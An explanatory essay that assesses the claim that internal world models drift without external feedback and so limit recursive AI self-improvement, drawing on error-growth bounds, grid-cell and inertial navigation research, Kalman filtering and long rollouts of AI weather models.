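# Do internal world models drift without external feedback, and does that limit AI self-improvement?

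## The argument that internal models drift, and the terms it uses

An internal model, or world model, is whatever a system uses to predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. A rat crossing a dark room relies on one, and so does a robot that works out where its arm will end up before moving it. Such a model lets a system learn without acting, by simulating an action and adjusting to the simulated result. This often takes much less time and effort than trial and error in the world, but a simulation inherits the model's mistakes, and those mistakes can grow as the simulation continues. Some people think this limits how far AI systems could improve themselves.

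*Recursive Superintelligence (Singularity) is Constrained by Drift* (2025), a short unsigned essay dated 21 April 2025, puts the case compactly. Its author works on neuroscience theory at Brains in Silicon, a Stanford laboratory for neuromorphic computing, meaning computer hardware modelled on the brain. According to Stanford University's profile *Kwabena Boahen*, Boahen, a professor of bioengineering and electrical engineering, founded the lab. The essay's author had been studying how animals locate themselves in unfamiliar surroundings, and had found that the brain's estimate of position drifts significantly without outside stimuli. Building a system called Corvus had taught the same lesson: even with inertial navigation, which works out position from measured motion, perfect navigation without external input proved impossible. From these two experiences the essay generalises to all intelligence.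 Its steps are roughly these:

1. No agent can verify from the inside, with complete accuracy, that an action will succeed, because real systems are partly random and often chaotic.
2. To learn faster, agents build internal models and simulate actions in them, but these models are approximate.
3. Every system that is less than 100% accurate has "drift that grows exponentially over large time-scales".
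4. Only external input can recalibrate the model.
5. So even a self-improving superintelligence depends on feedback from outside.
6. Better models reduce the input needed per improvement. That amount can approach zero but never reach it.

The essay's conclusion is milder than its title. It rules out a "perfect singularity", in which a system improves with no input, but allows that something very close to one might be possible. It also proposes measuring intelligence by how much input a system needs per improvement. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which the essay supports from experience but does not derive.

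### The terms

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a world model much as above, as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how an agent's actions affect those changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adds that such a model compresses the workings of the physical world under finite computing resources, since no engineered system can reproduce them in full. That definition makes step 2 true almost automatically for the physical world. Step 2 need not hold for other environments, since a chess program can contain the rules of chess exactly.

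A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each output of the model becomes its next input. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, write it as a recursion in which the model takes its predicted state at step k and an action, and returns the predicted state at step k+1, up to a horizon H. Nothing from the world enters the calculation after the starting state. Drift is the growth of the gap between the predicted state and the true state while no observation corrects the prediction.

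External feedback is a signal whose content is not determined by the learner's own beliefs. Examples include sensor readings and the results of experiments or games. The verdict of a sound proof checker, a program that accepts only valid proofs, also counts, even if the checker runs on the same computer as the learner, because it rejects a faulty proof however confident the learner is in it. A model's evaluation of its own answer does not count. The essay describes external feedback as input from the environment, which fits robotics better than mathematics, although the essay includes both kinds of task.

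Distribution shift happens when a model receives inputs unlike those it learned from, where its errors are usually larger. A rollout can cause this even if the world hasn't changed, because each small error moves the next input a little further from familiar states. New behaviour can also cause it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tested a set of models trained on recordings of random actions. Without a stabilising component in the network, their rollouts stayed under control when the actions were random, but exploded when the actions came from more competent agents. A system that improves will tend to have this problem, because its better behaviour leads to situations its old data did not cover.

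Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself and each gain makes it better at producing further gains. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

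I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as an open question about the returns to reinvested intelligence. He compares those returns to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, and Yudkowsky asks which case applies to intelligence. The drift argument is about the supply of outside correction, which is a different quantity, and whether needing that correction would keep k low is a separate question.

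Researchers also use "self-improvement" for much more modest things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard. The survey counts self-improvement as open-ended only when the system also changes the standard or its method of improvement, with no fixed external reference. A bounded system has external feedback built in, so step 5 does not apply to it.

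### How error grows from one step to the next

One inequality is enough to examine step 3:

error(t+1) ≤ L × error(t) + e

Here error(t) is the distance between the predicted state and the true state after t steps, and e is the largest error the model can make in a single step from a correct starting point. L is the error multiplier, the factor by which one step enlarges or shrinks the existing error; mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the multi-step bound for learned models to 2018 work by Asadi and colleagues, and *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) calls the bound "classical in spirit".

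The derivation is short. Suppose the current estimate is off by error(t), and run the model once from the estimate and once from the true state. The two outputs lie at most L × error(t) apart, because that is what L means. The output from the true state lies at most e from the true next state. The distance from the predicted state to the true one cannot exceed those two distances added together. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with world models, proves the bound in this form. Starting from zero error and applying it t times gives

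error(t) ≤ e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1))

With e = 0.01, the bound works out as follows:

| Error multiplier | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| L = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | about 1,378 |

In the top row, the error levels off at e/(1−L), which is 0.1. In the middle row it grows linearly, and in the bottom row exponentially. All three models have the same e, so they are equally approximate in the sense that matters for step 3. An approximate model's error grows exponentially only if the multiplier is above 1.

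Errors can grow exponentially even when the model is perfect (e = 0). If the initial state is off by 0.01 and every step multiplies the error by exactly 1.1, the error after 100 steps is about 138. This happens in chaotic systems, where even a perfect simulation goes wrong because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. At L = 0.9, the same initial error shrinks almost to zero.

The multiplier L also determines how often a system needs correcting and how much a more accurate model helps. Suppose an application can tolerate an error of 1. With the figures above, a system with L = 1.1 may need a correction by step 26 and a system with L = 1 by about step 100, while a system with L = 0.9 never needs one. If the model becomes ten times more accurate (e = 0.001), the system with L = 1 can run ten times longer before it may need a correction, about 1,000 steps. With L = 1.1, that point moves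 only from step 26 to step 49. In step 6 of the essay, better models drive the need for input towards zero. At L = 1.1 this would happen slowly, unless the improvement also lowered L.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction. When errors are random and independent and L = 1, they partly cancel, and the typical error after 100 steps is nearer 0.1 than 1. If a model keeps its position estimates inside the ten-metre room, they also cannot be wrong by 1,378 metres. Song and Cai's experiments show how loose such bounds can be. They estimated an amplification factor for models that predict the state of a 50-node network, and got values far above 1 for all seven network shapes they tried. The factor was largest, about 225, for the network in which every node connects to every other, yet none of the three runs on that network diverged. All three runs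 diverged on a network with a few heavily connected hubs, where the factor was only 24.

A multiplier above 1 therefore makes an explosion possible but not certain, so experiments are needed to show what real models do. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared learned models over lengthening rollouts. One of them, MoSim, had relatively low error over short stretches, but its error then grew exponentially. The researchers link this growth to MoSim predicting each state only from the one immediately before it. The errors of the other three models changed much less as the rollouts lengthened. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. In the offline-learning experiments that compared random with competent actions, 16 of 18 setups exploded without layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals inside a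 network. Adding it consistently prevented the explosion.

The essay's pessimistic argument fits some domains better than others. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L > 1 as the norm for chaotic systems and for robots handling objects, where a slight difference in contact can change the outcome. It attributes the amplification to the recursion rather than to the modelling error itself. A model that predicts the state 50 steps ahead directly has no intermediate predictions in which an error could grow, though the direct prediction may be hard to learn.

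Treating e and L as constants is an idealisation that fails under distribution shift. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same bound with L taken from the real dynamics instead of the learned model, so e has to cover the model's errors at every state the rollout visits, including predicted states unlike any in the training data. In the *ATLAS* version, e covers only states on the true path, but L has to hold for the learned model wherever the rollout strays from that path. In both versions, a rollout that reaches unfamiliar states can drift faster than tests on familiar ones would suggest.

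### Two kinds of error

In the essay, "drift" covers two kinds of error. State error is a mistake about the present situation, such as where the system is. Model error is a mistake about how the world works, such as what happens if the system turns left. Zidan and colleagues distinguish them in their notation, where s is the state the system infers from its history of observations and actions, and θ is the set of parameters that holds what it has learned about how states change. One observation can correct s immediately without changing θ. Correcting θ takes learning, usually from many comparisons between prediction and outcome.

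A walker in fog counts paces and believes each pace is one centimetre longer than it is. After 100 paces the estimated position is off by a metre, which is the L = 1 row of the table measured in metres. A signpost at a known location lets the walker correct the position but not the pace length, so the next 100 paces produce another metre of error. With two signposts a known distance apart, the walker can also compare the count with the distance and correct the pace length. The estimate then drifts more slowly, so signposts can be further apart.

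The essay's evidence is mostly about state error, but its conclusion about superintelligence is largely about model error, since the improvement it discusses is building better representations of the world. An animal whose sense of position drifts in the dark may still understand perfectly well how walking changes position. Its need for regular position fixes does not show that knowledge decays without them. A model left unused for a year keeps the same parameters, and in a stable world it is no less accurate. Model error can grow when the world changes but the model does not, or when the system retrains on its own predictions and so builds its mistakes into its parameters.

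How much the argument proves about a system, whether a rat's sense of position or an AI that does AI research, therefore depends on how error grows, what corrects it, and what happens when the correction stops.

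## Finding the way without landmarks: grid cells and inertial navigation

*Recursive Superintelligence (Singularity) is Constrained by Drift* bases its claim of exponential drift on two systems, the brain's sense of position and inertial navigation. Both rely on path integration, also known as dead reckoning, which starts from a known position and adds each measured movement to the previous estimate. Any error in the previous estimate therefore carries over in full to the new one. In the error formula this is the case L = 1, which predicts that the error grows steadily, not exponentially. Neuroscientists have measured this growth in mice, and for inertial navigation it follows from simple mechanics.

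### How grid cells track position

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region closely connected to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, called its firing fields, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Cells that share a spacing and an orientation make up a module. Their lattices are shifted copies of one another, so the set of cells active at any moment indicates which part of a lattice tile the animal is in. The pattern persists for a while in darkness, which is one reason many neuroscientists think grid cells take part in path integration.

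Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, simulated a module as a sheet of neurons that inhibit their neighbours. The activity settles into a regular pattern of blobs, and signals about the animal's speed and direction push the pattern across the sheet. In the version where the sheet's opposite edges join, when noise distorts the pattern, the connections between neurons restore its shape within a few hundred milliseconds, so the multiplier for distortions is below 1. Noise can also shift the whole pattern sideways, and nothing pushes it back because every shifted copy is equally stable. The multiplier for position is therefore equal to 1.

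Without noise, a network of about 16,000 neurons had an error of less than 15 cm in its estimate of the simulated animal's position after 20 minutes and 260 m of running. Burak and Fiete then made the neurons fire irregularly and kept the animal still. The square of the drift grew in proportion to time, as in a random walk, so the typical drift doubled when the time quadrupled. Networks with more neurons stayed accurate for proportionally longer. For plausible sizes and noise levels, the limit was between 1 and 10 minutes, or 10 to 100 m of travel.

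### Drift in running mice

Hardcastle, Ganguli and Giocomo (2015), in *Environmental Boundaries as an Error Correction Mechanism for Grid Cells*, looked for such drift in recordings of 91 grid cells from 11 mice exploring a square arena one metre across. They measured the distance from each spike to the centre of the nearest firing field. On runs where the mouse stayed away from the walls for more than 60 seconds, this distance averaged 1.12 field radii in the 20 seconds after the mouse left a wall and 1.29 in the 20 seconds before it reached one again. The average radius was 9 cm, so the increase was about 1.5 cm. Runs of 20 to 60 seconds showed no significant increase.

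The error grew with the time and distance since the mouse last encountered a wall, whether it was near the edge or the middle. In a straight-line fit, the error grew by about 0.01 cm per second. At that rate, the pattern would take about half an hour to shift by half the median grid spacing of 35 cm, and a cell would then fire midway between its proper fields. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because only 134 runs lasted more than a minute.

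The spikes could have strayed because the fields had blurred or because the whole pattern had moved. Hardcastle and colleagues tested this by checking whether a cell fired just outside its field as the mouse entered and as it left. Blurring would add spikes on every side of the field, whereas a shift would add them mainly on one side. The recordings matched a shift, and fields that a mouse crossed within ten seconds of each other tended to shift in the same direction. The error therefore carried over from one moment to the next, as expected when L = 1.

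Walls corrected the error only in the direction perpendicular to them. A long straight wall gives an animal no information about its position along the wall. After a mouse met the north or south wall, its grid cells became more accurate along the north–south axis, and the east and west walls had the same effect along the east–west axis. Error also fell on runs where the mouse came no closer than 7 cm to a wall, so it did not have to touch one.

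How drift grows with distance is clearer in darkness. Wen, Sorscher and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments*, recorded from mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed while screens showed a virtual track or nothing. With the screens dark, the angle at which the mouse's path crossed the grid pattern drifted by an amount that grew as the square root of the distance run. The diffusion constant D, which measures how fast the angle wanders, was 1.16 square degrees per metre. If D is the mean squared drift per metre, the typical drift after 100 m is √(1.16 × 100), or about 10.8°. If the mean squared drift is 2D times the distance, as is the usual convention in physics, the typical drift is about 15.2°. Either way, the typical drift after 400 m is only double that after 100 m.

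Grid spacing changed by less than 5% over 100 m, so the brain's measure of distance was fairly stable while its measure of direction drifted, which harms navigation. If a traveller walked straight ahead with a sense of direction that drifted at the mice's rate, each stretch of the walk would add a sideways error proportional to the current error in angle. The total sideways error would therefore grow as distance to the power 1.5, typically reaching about 11 m after 100 m under the first convention for D and 15 m under the second.

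Freely moving mice may lose the pattern faster than this. Pérez-Escobar and colleagues (2016), in *Visual landmarks sharpen grid cell metric and confer context specificity*, realigned each cell's map every time the cell fired and looked only at the next ten seconds, which removes most of the effect of slow drift in position. The grid was still weaker in darkness than in light. In some cells, the six firing fields that normally surround a central one merged into a ring. We would expect a ring if the cells still registered distance while the mouse's sense of direction drifted, though the experiment cannot exclude other kinds of noise.

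In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (Peng, Throm and colleagues, 2025), drift in the grid predicted where mice went wrong. In complete darkness, a mouse left its home base and searched a round 80 cm arena for a lever whose position varied. Pressing the lever released food at the home base, and the mouse then had to find its way back. After longer searches, the grid's orientation had drifted more and the mice made larger homing errors, though they still did better than chance. On individual trials, the direction of the drift correlated with the direction in which the mouse headed home, whether the researchers measured the drift during the search, at the lever or on the way back.

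This analysis covered 24 sessions from seven mice. Half the sessions came from one mouse, but the main results held when it was excluded. The correlation doesn't prove that grid cells guide the mouse's movement, because grid cells and behaviour could both follow an error that arises earlier in the brain. Peng and colleagues leave open whether path integration happens in the grid cells themselves or upstream of them.

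The lever, like the walls, corrected only part of the estimate. Within seconds of the mouse reaching the lever, the grid pattern shifted to a fixed position relative to it, and the cells then tracked distance from the lever. The pattern's orientation didn't change, so the error in direction that had built up during the search remained and affected the journey home.

People seem to drift in a similar way. *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans* (Stangl, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) used an equation for random drift to separate the causes of people's path-integration errors. In every age group, the main cause was unbiased noise that accumulated with distance travelled rather than elapsed time. This fits noise in measuring movement better than noise in remembering a position, since memory noise would also build up while a person stands still. It also differs from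 the simulations by Burak and Fiete, in which a stationary animal's estimate of its position drifts.

### Errors in inertial navigation

An inertial navigation unit measures acceleration with accelerometers and rotation with gyroscopes. It adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. If an accelerometer has a constant bias b, meaning that it always reads too high by b, the velocity error after time t is b × t and the position error is

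½ × b × t²

A bias of 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravitational acceleration, produces a position error of 1.8 m after one minute and 180 m after ten.

Gyroscope bias makes the position error grow faster. Accelerometers respond to gravity as well as to motion, so the unit has to subtract gravity, and it needs its gyroscopes to work out which way is down. If its calculated "down" is off by a small angle θ (in radians), it counts a part of gravity equal to g × θ as sideways acceleration. A constant gyroscope bias makes θ, and therefore the false acceleration, grow in proportion to time t, so the velocity error grows with t² and the position error with t³. For a bias of 0.1° per hour, the position error is about 17 cm after one minute and 171 m after ten. The position error from this gyroscope starts out much smaller than the error from the accelerometer, but is nearly as large after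 ten minutes.

Over longer times, the Earth's curvature limits some of these errors, because "down" points in slightly different directions in different places. If the calculated position is too far east, the unit also uses the "down" for that more easterly place. Part of gravity then looks like a westward acceleration, which pulls the calculated position back towards the true one. This makes the error oscillate with a period of about 84 minutes, which is called a Schuler oscillation. With the accelerometer bias above, the horizontal error swings between zero and about 1.3 km instead of growing as t². The error from the gyroscope bias keeps growing, but its average growth slows from t³ to roughly linear, at about 11 km per hour.

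Altitude is an exception, because its drift is exponential. Gravity weakens slightly with height. If the calculated height is too great, the unit subtracts too little gravity and computes a false upward acceleration, which increases the calculated height further. Without other information, an initial error of 1 m becomes about 280 m in an hour. Aircraft therefore combine inertial height measurements with another source, usually a barometric altimeter.

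### When drift becomes exponential

An error grows exponentially only if it increases its own rate of growth. This happens in the height calculation and in chaotic systems such as the weather. In the rest of inertial navigation, over the first minutes, a bias produces a growing velocity error, which produces a faster-growing position error, but the position error has almost no effect on the bias or the velocity. Each error therefore grows with a power of time one higher than that of the error that causes it. Over longer times, errors in the horizontal calculation do feed back on themselves, but the feedback counteracts them.

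The essay is right that both of its systems drift, but except for inertial altitude, the drift grows as a square root or another power of time or distance. The essay's phrase "over large time-scales" makes its claim harder to defend, because horizontal inertial errors grow more slowly in the long run than at first. Someone who tests a navigation unit for a few minutes could easily mistake a cubic curve for an exponential one, since both seem to rise steeply. But an exponential has a constant doubling time, while an error that grows as t³ takes about 16 seconds to double after the first minute and 2.6 minutes after the tenth.

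This affects how much a better model reduces the need for correction. In a random walk, the time to reach a given typical error rises with the square of the improvement, so a system with a tenth of the noise can run a hundred times longer. For navigation, then, it is realistic to expect that better internal models will greatly reduce the need for outside input. At L = 1.1, by contrast, a tenfold improvement less than doubled the time before a correction might be needed.

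### Correcting drift with a Kalman filter

Engineers usually correct drift with a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose a robot moves along a line. Each step adds a random error with variance 1 to its position estimate, where variance is the average squared error. A sensor also measures the robot's position, with an error variance of 4. If P is the variance of the estimate's error, each step of the filter works as follows:

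1. The filter adds the measured movement to the estimate and adds 1 to P.
2. It computes the gain, K = P/(P + 4).
3. It moves the estimate towards the sensor reading by a fraction K of the gap between them.
4. It multiplies P by 1 − K, because the reading has made the estimate more certain.

Starting from a perfectly known position, the variances develop like this:

| Step | Variance with no fixes | Variance before the fix | Gain | Variance after the fix |
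|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.31 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.24 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.56 | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.56 | 0.39 | 1.56 |

The variance stops changing when one step of movement adds as much as one fix removes. That happens when P = 4(P + 1)/(P + 5), which gives P = (√17 − 1)/2, or about 1.56. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so after 100 steps it is 1.25 with fixes and 10 without them. The sensor alone would give a typical error of 2, so the drifting internal model still improves the result.

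Each fix leaves 61% of the predicted error, so the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.61 and the error levels off. If fixes come only once every ten steps, the variance rises from about 3.1 just after a fix to about 13.1 just before the next. Any regular schedule of fixes keeps the error bounded at L = 1, but systems with L > 1 may need a minimum rate of feedback.

The mouse data resemble this scheme in some respects, though they don't show that the brain computes variances. A Kalman filter that receives a north–south measurement corrects the north–south error but not an unrelated east–west error, and the walls had a similar effect. In Wen and colleagues' virtual tracks, landmarks pulled the grid pattern only part of the way towards particular positions, as a gain between 0 and 1 would.

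A filter also depends on the quality of its outside signal. If the sensor always reads 3 m too far east, the estimate will end up 3 m too far east, however many readings arrive. Wen and colleagues produced a similar error by moving landmarks that mice used to find a hidden reward. The grid pattern became distorted and did not recover during the blocks of 40 trials, but the mice were as accurate as before within ten trials. A simulation suggested that a region downstream of the grid cells could make this possible by relearning how to read the grid. In a separate experiment with rearranged landmarks, a model of the grid cells fitted best when its landmark connections stayed fixed. On this account, landmarks correct the state of the grid network moment by moment, while slower corrections to the animal's model of its surroundings happen elsewhere.

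In inertial navigation, one filter can do both jobs. Engineers add the accelerometer bias to the quantities the filter estimates. While satellite fixes are available, a bias repeatedly shifts the predicted position away from the measured one in the same direction, and the filter adjusts its bias estimate to close the gap. If this reduces the uncorrected bias from 0.001 to 0.0001 m/s² before the vehicle enters a tunnel, the bias causes a position error of 18 m instead of 180 m after ten minutes without a signal.

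## AI weather and climate models run on their own output

The atmosphere fits the claim of exponential drift better than navigation does, because it is chaotic. In a chaotic system, two almost identical states develop into completely different ones. While the difference between them is small, it grows by a roughly constant factor per day, which meteorologists usually express as a doubling time. If the error at the start is E and the doubling time is d days, the error after t days is

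E × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless after ten days, when the error is about 1,000 times its starting size (2^10 is 1,024). With instruments that halve the starting error, the forecast takes one more day to reach that same level of error. Reducing the starting error tenfold adds 3.3 days, and extending the forecast to 20 days requires about a thousandfold reduction.

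### The two-week limit

Meteorologists have long thought that day-by-day forecasts cannot be useful beyond about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces this figure to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere and extrapolated from that. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

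In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, gave a reason for a stricter limit. Errors at small scales, such as a misplaced thundercloud, grow much faster than errors at the scale of a storm system, and gradually spread to larger scales. The smaller the starting error, the faster it grows at first, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error adds a day, the second adds half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, all the improvements together never add more than two days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from plain exponential growth, whose rate does not depend on the size of the error.

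The difference matters for the drift essay's claim that the input needed per improvement can approach zero. Under plain exponential error growth, greater accuracy can stretch the time between observations without limit, though only slowly. Under the real butterfly effect, that time has an upper limit, so following the actual weather requires fresh observations at some minimum rate. Researchers still dispute how long the limit is. According to Vonich and Hakim, simulations fine enough to represent storm clouds give a limit of about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

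### Slower error growth in AI models

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere, including temperature, wind and humidity at many heights, and predicts the state a short time later, usually six hours. Longer forecasts are rollouts, in which the model uses each prediction as input for the next. Most of these models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

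These models are chaotic too. Vonich and Hakim ran Google DeepMind's GraphCast twice from starting states that differed by a little random noise. From the third day, the difference between the two forecasts doubled about once a day, an error multiplier of L = 1.19 for each six-hour step. It then levelled off, because two forecasts can differ only as much as two unrelated states of the weather do. The drift is therefore exponential only in its early part, and the error hardly grows over the "large time-scales" in the essay's claim.

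However, AI weather models seem to lack the real butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow faster than larger ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny and moderate errors grew at the same rate in every model they tested at the usual step length. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest processes. A network can learn how these processes affect the large scales on average without reproducing the rapid error growth they cause.

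Their clearest evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations with slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. They trained networks of the same design on either the slow variables at coarse time intervals or all the variables at the finest interval. The networks trained on all the variables behaved much more like the true system, but their large-scale forecasts were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained on coarse data. In the coarse-data networks, large-scale errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

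Pangu-Weather, a model with separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, showed the same trade-off. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days, but the 1-hour network's error growth was closer to what the butterfly effect predicts. This comparison is harder to interpret because the 1-hour network also takes 24 times as many steps per day, so it has more chances to add new errors.

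*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts at once. In all four, errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the models did not reproduce the fast initial growth of errors at small scales. Most of the evidence for this comes from one model, NeuralGCM, because the forecasts of the other three already differed at small scales about as much as they could. The test also covered only one starting date.

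A more complete model of the world can therefore drift faster than a less complete one. Leaving out fast processes lowers the error multiplier, but the model can then no longer forecast those processes.

### Two-year rollouts

Developers built most of these models for forecasts of up to about 15 days. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them over two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps, without any new observations. An error that doubled every day for two years would grow by a factor with 220 digits.

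They looked for three kinds of failure. In a blow-up, the highest or lowest value anywhere on the globe grows exponentially and leaves the historical range. A model loses the seasons when its weather differs from the normal for that date by more than real weather from 30 days earlier or later would. A small-scale excess means features less than 400 km across hold more energy than they ever did in ERA5 between 1990 and 2019. The table gives the day on which each failure began for air temperature near the ground.

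| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons | Small-scale excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none | none |
| SFNO | none | none | none |
| DLESyM | none | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | 126 | none |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

All eight models are approximate and learned from ERA5, but only half blew up. Pangu-Weather didn't blow up, but it settled into a state that no longer changed with the seasons. The results vary somewhat with the variable and the starting date. Over ten starting dates, GraphCast's temperature blew up after 305 days on average and FourCastNet's after 6. In AIFS, the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one measure of pressure blew up near the poles within about three weeks while the rest of the globe looked normal. Even the stable models had trouble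 about 16 km up, where Aurora's humidity lost its seasonal pattern after 161 days and SFNO's temperature blew up in some runs.

In GraphCast and AIFS, the errors began as excess energy at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (Cai and Lin, 2026) describes how distribution shift could cause this kind of runaway growth, because errors make the model's next inputs less familiar and unfamiliar inputs lead to larger errors. After a single step, the predictions of the paper's model looked right even to an expert, but a simple classifier could tell them from real weather almost every time.

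A detectable difference isn't necessarily harmful, so two other results matter more. Errors grew more slowly when a model predicted a distant time directly instead of through a chain of steps. Training the model further with its own one-step predictions as inputs reduced both the long-range error and the shift away from real weather.

### Why some models remain stable

Lehmann and colleagues added random noise to the starting weather. The noise in each variable was as large as that variable's normal variation. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise within days and then produced realistic weather, but in GraphCast the noise grew exponentially. When the starting state was a picture of a cat, Aurora produced plausible weather after about 50 steps.

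Removing the noise did not bring back the original forecast. The gap between the noisy and undisturbed runs shrank at first, then widened as the two developed different weather. So the multiplier is below 1 for errors that make the state unrealistic, and above 1 for errors that turn one realistic state into another. Burak and Fiete's simulated grid cells likewise corrected the shape of their pattern but not its position.

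The stable models do not appear to be replaying weather they were trained on. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by starting Aurora and SFNO from pure noise, and each run produced a different history. The states in year-long rollouts were also not unusually close to any single moment in the training data.

Most of these models receive the date as an input, and their seasons depend on it. When Aurora and AIFS received January weather but a June date, their forecasts turned to June weather within days. If the date stayed fixed, the seasons disappeared. Pangu-Weather has no date input, which probably explains why it lost its seasons. A small version of Aurora trained without the date also remained stable but had no seasons. The date keeps a model's seasons in step with the calendar. This correction needs no observations, because a computer can work out the date by counting time steps from the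 start.

One-step accuracy was a poor guide to how the models behaved over long runs. When Lehmann and colleagues removed certain internal connections from the small Aurora, its one-step error rose by only about 11%, but it lost the seasonal cycle within 8 days. Training the small Aurora to predict the change in the weather instead of the new state made it blow up after 72 days. The same training method improved SFNO, so its effect on stability depends on the model.

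### Staying realistic and staying accurate

Two years into a rollout, Aurora's January weather still looks realistic, but its weather on a particular day is unrelated to the real weather on that day. A forecast has to be accurate about the particular day, while a climate model only needs to get the statistics right, such as how often heatwaves occur and how temperature varies over the year. Those statistics can stay accurate long after the simulated daily weather has stopped matching the real weather.

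Climate emulators, AI models designed for such long runs, rely on this. Lehmann and colleagues cite ACE2, which has run stably for 1,000 years, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components. NeuralGCM ran stably for 40 years from 22 of 37 starting points, so its stability depends on where it starts.

A stable run can also be unrealistic. In ten-year runs, Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM produced plausible hot and cold extremes, but these tended to be milder and rarer than the real ones. The models also learned from past weather, and a rollout that receives no new observations would contain no evidence that the climate had changed, so their model error could grow unnoticed.

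*Thermalizer* (Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna, 2025) used a separate network to remove noise from rollouts of simulated turbulent flows, which are chaotic but have stable long-run statistics. One network predicted the next state. A second, a diffusion model trained to remove noise from snapshots of the flow, adjusted the rollout slightly whenever the state began to look unlike the training data. Rollouts that would otherwise have diverged remained realistic for up to 100,000 steps. The diffusion model had learned the general properties of such flows but had no information about the particular flow being predicted, so it could keep the rollout plausible but could not return it to the true path.

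*Diffusion-Based Rollouts as a Stabilization Mechanism for Long-Horizon Environmental Forecasting* (Vicens-Miquel, McGovern and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, comparing diffusion models with ordinary networks of the same design on two tasks. The first was to forecast water levels at three places on the Texas coast from the previous six hours of measurements. As the rollout went on, the models' own predictions replaced all the measurements in their input, and the models had no information about coming winds. Error grew more slowly with diffusion, most of all at Rockport, where the ordinary network was least stable, but neither method followed the actual rises and falls of the water there. At Bob Hall Pier, the most predictable of the three places, the diffusion forecasts moved closer to typical values as the rollout lengthened.

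In the second task, forecasting rain, the models received an hourly forecast from a physics-based weather model throughout the rollout. In two of the three regions, diffusion preserved the shape and location of rainy areas considerably better than the ordinary network. In Oklahoma, diffusion made little difference to the average error.

The two tasks differ in more than the information supplied, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that information. Still, neither method could predict a surge caused by a wind that could not be inferred from its inputs. The extra information in the rain task came from another model's forecast, which had received no new measurements since the start. A learner can therefore benefit from a better model as well as from new observations, but only while that model's forecast remains accurate.

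### Data assimilation

Weather centres keep their models from drifting for long by correcting them every few hours, a process called data assimilation. It works like a very large Kalman filter, usually combining a six-hour forecast with new observations.

If errors double every day, an existing error grows by 19% in six hours. Removing more than 16% of the error every six hours, for as long as the model runs, is enough to keep it from growing out of control, although each forecast also adds some new error.

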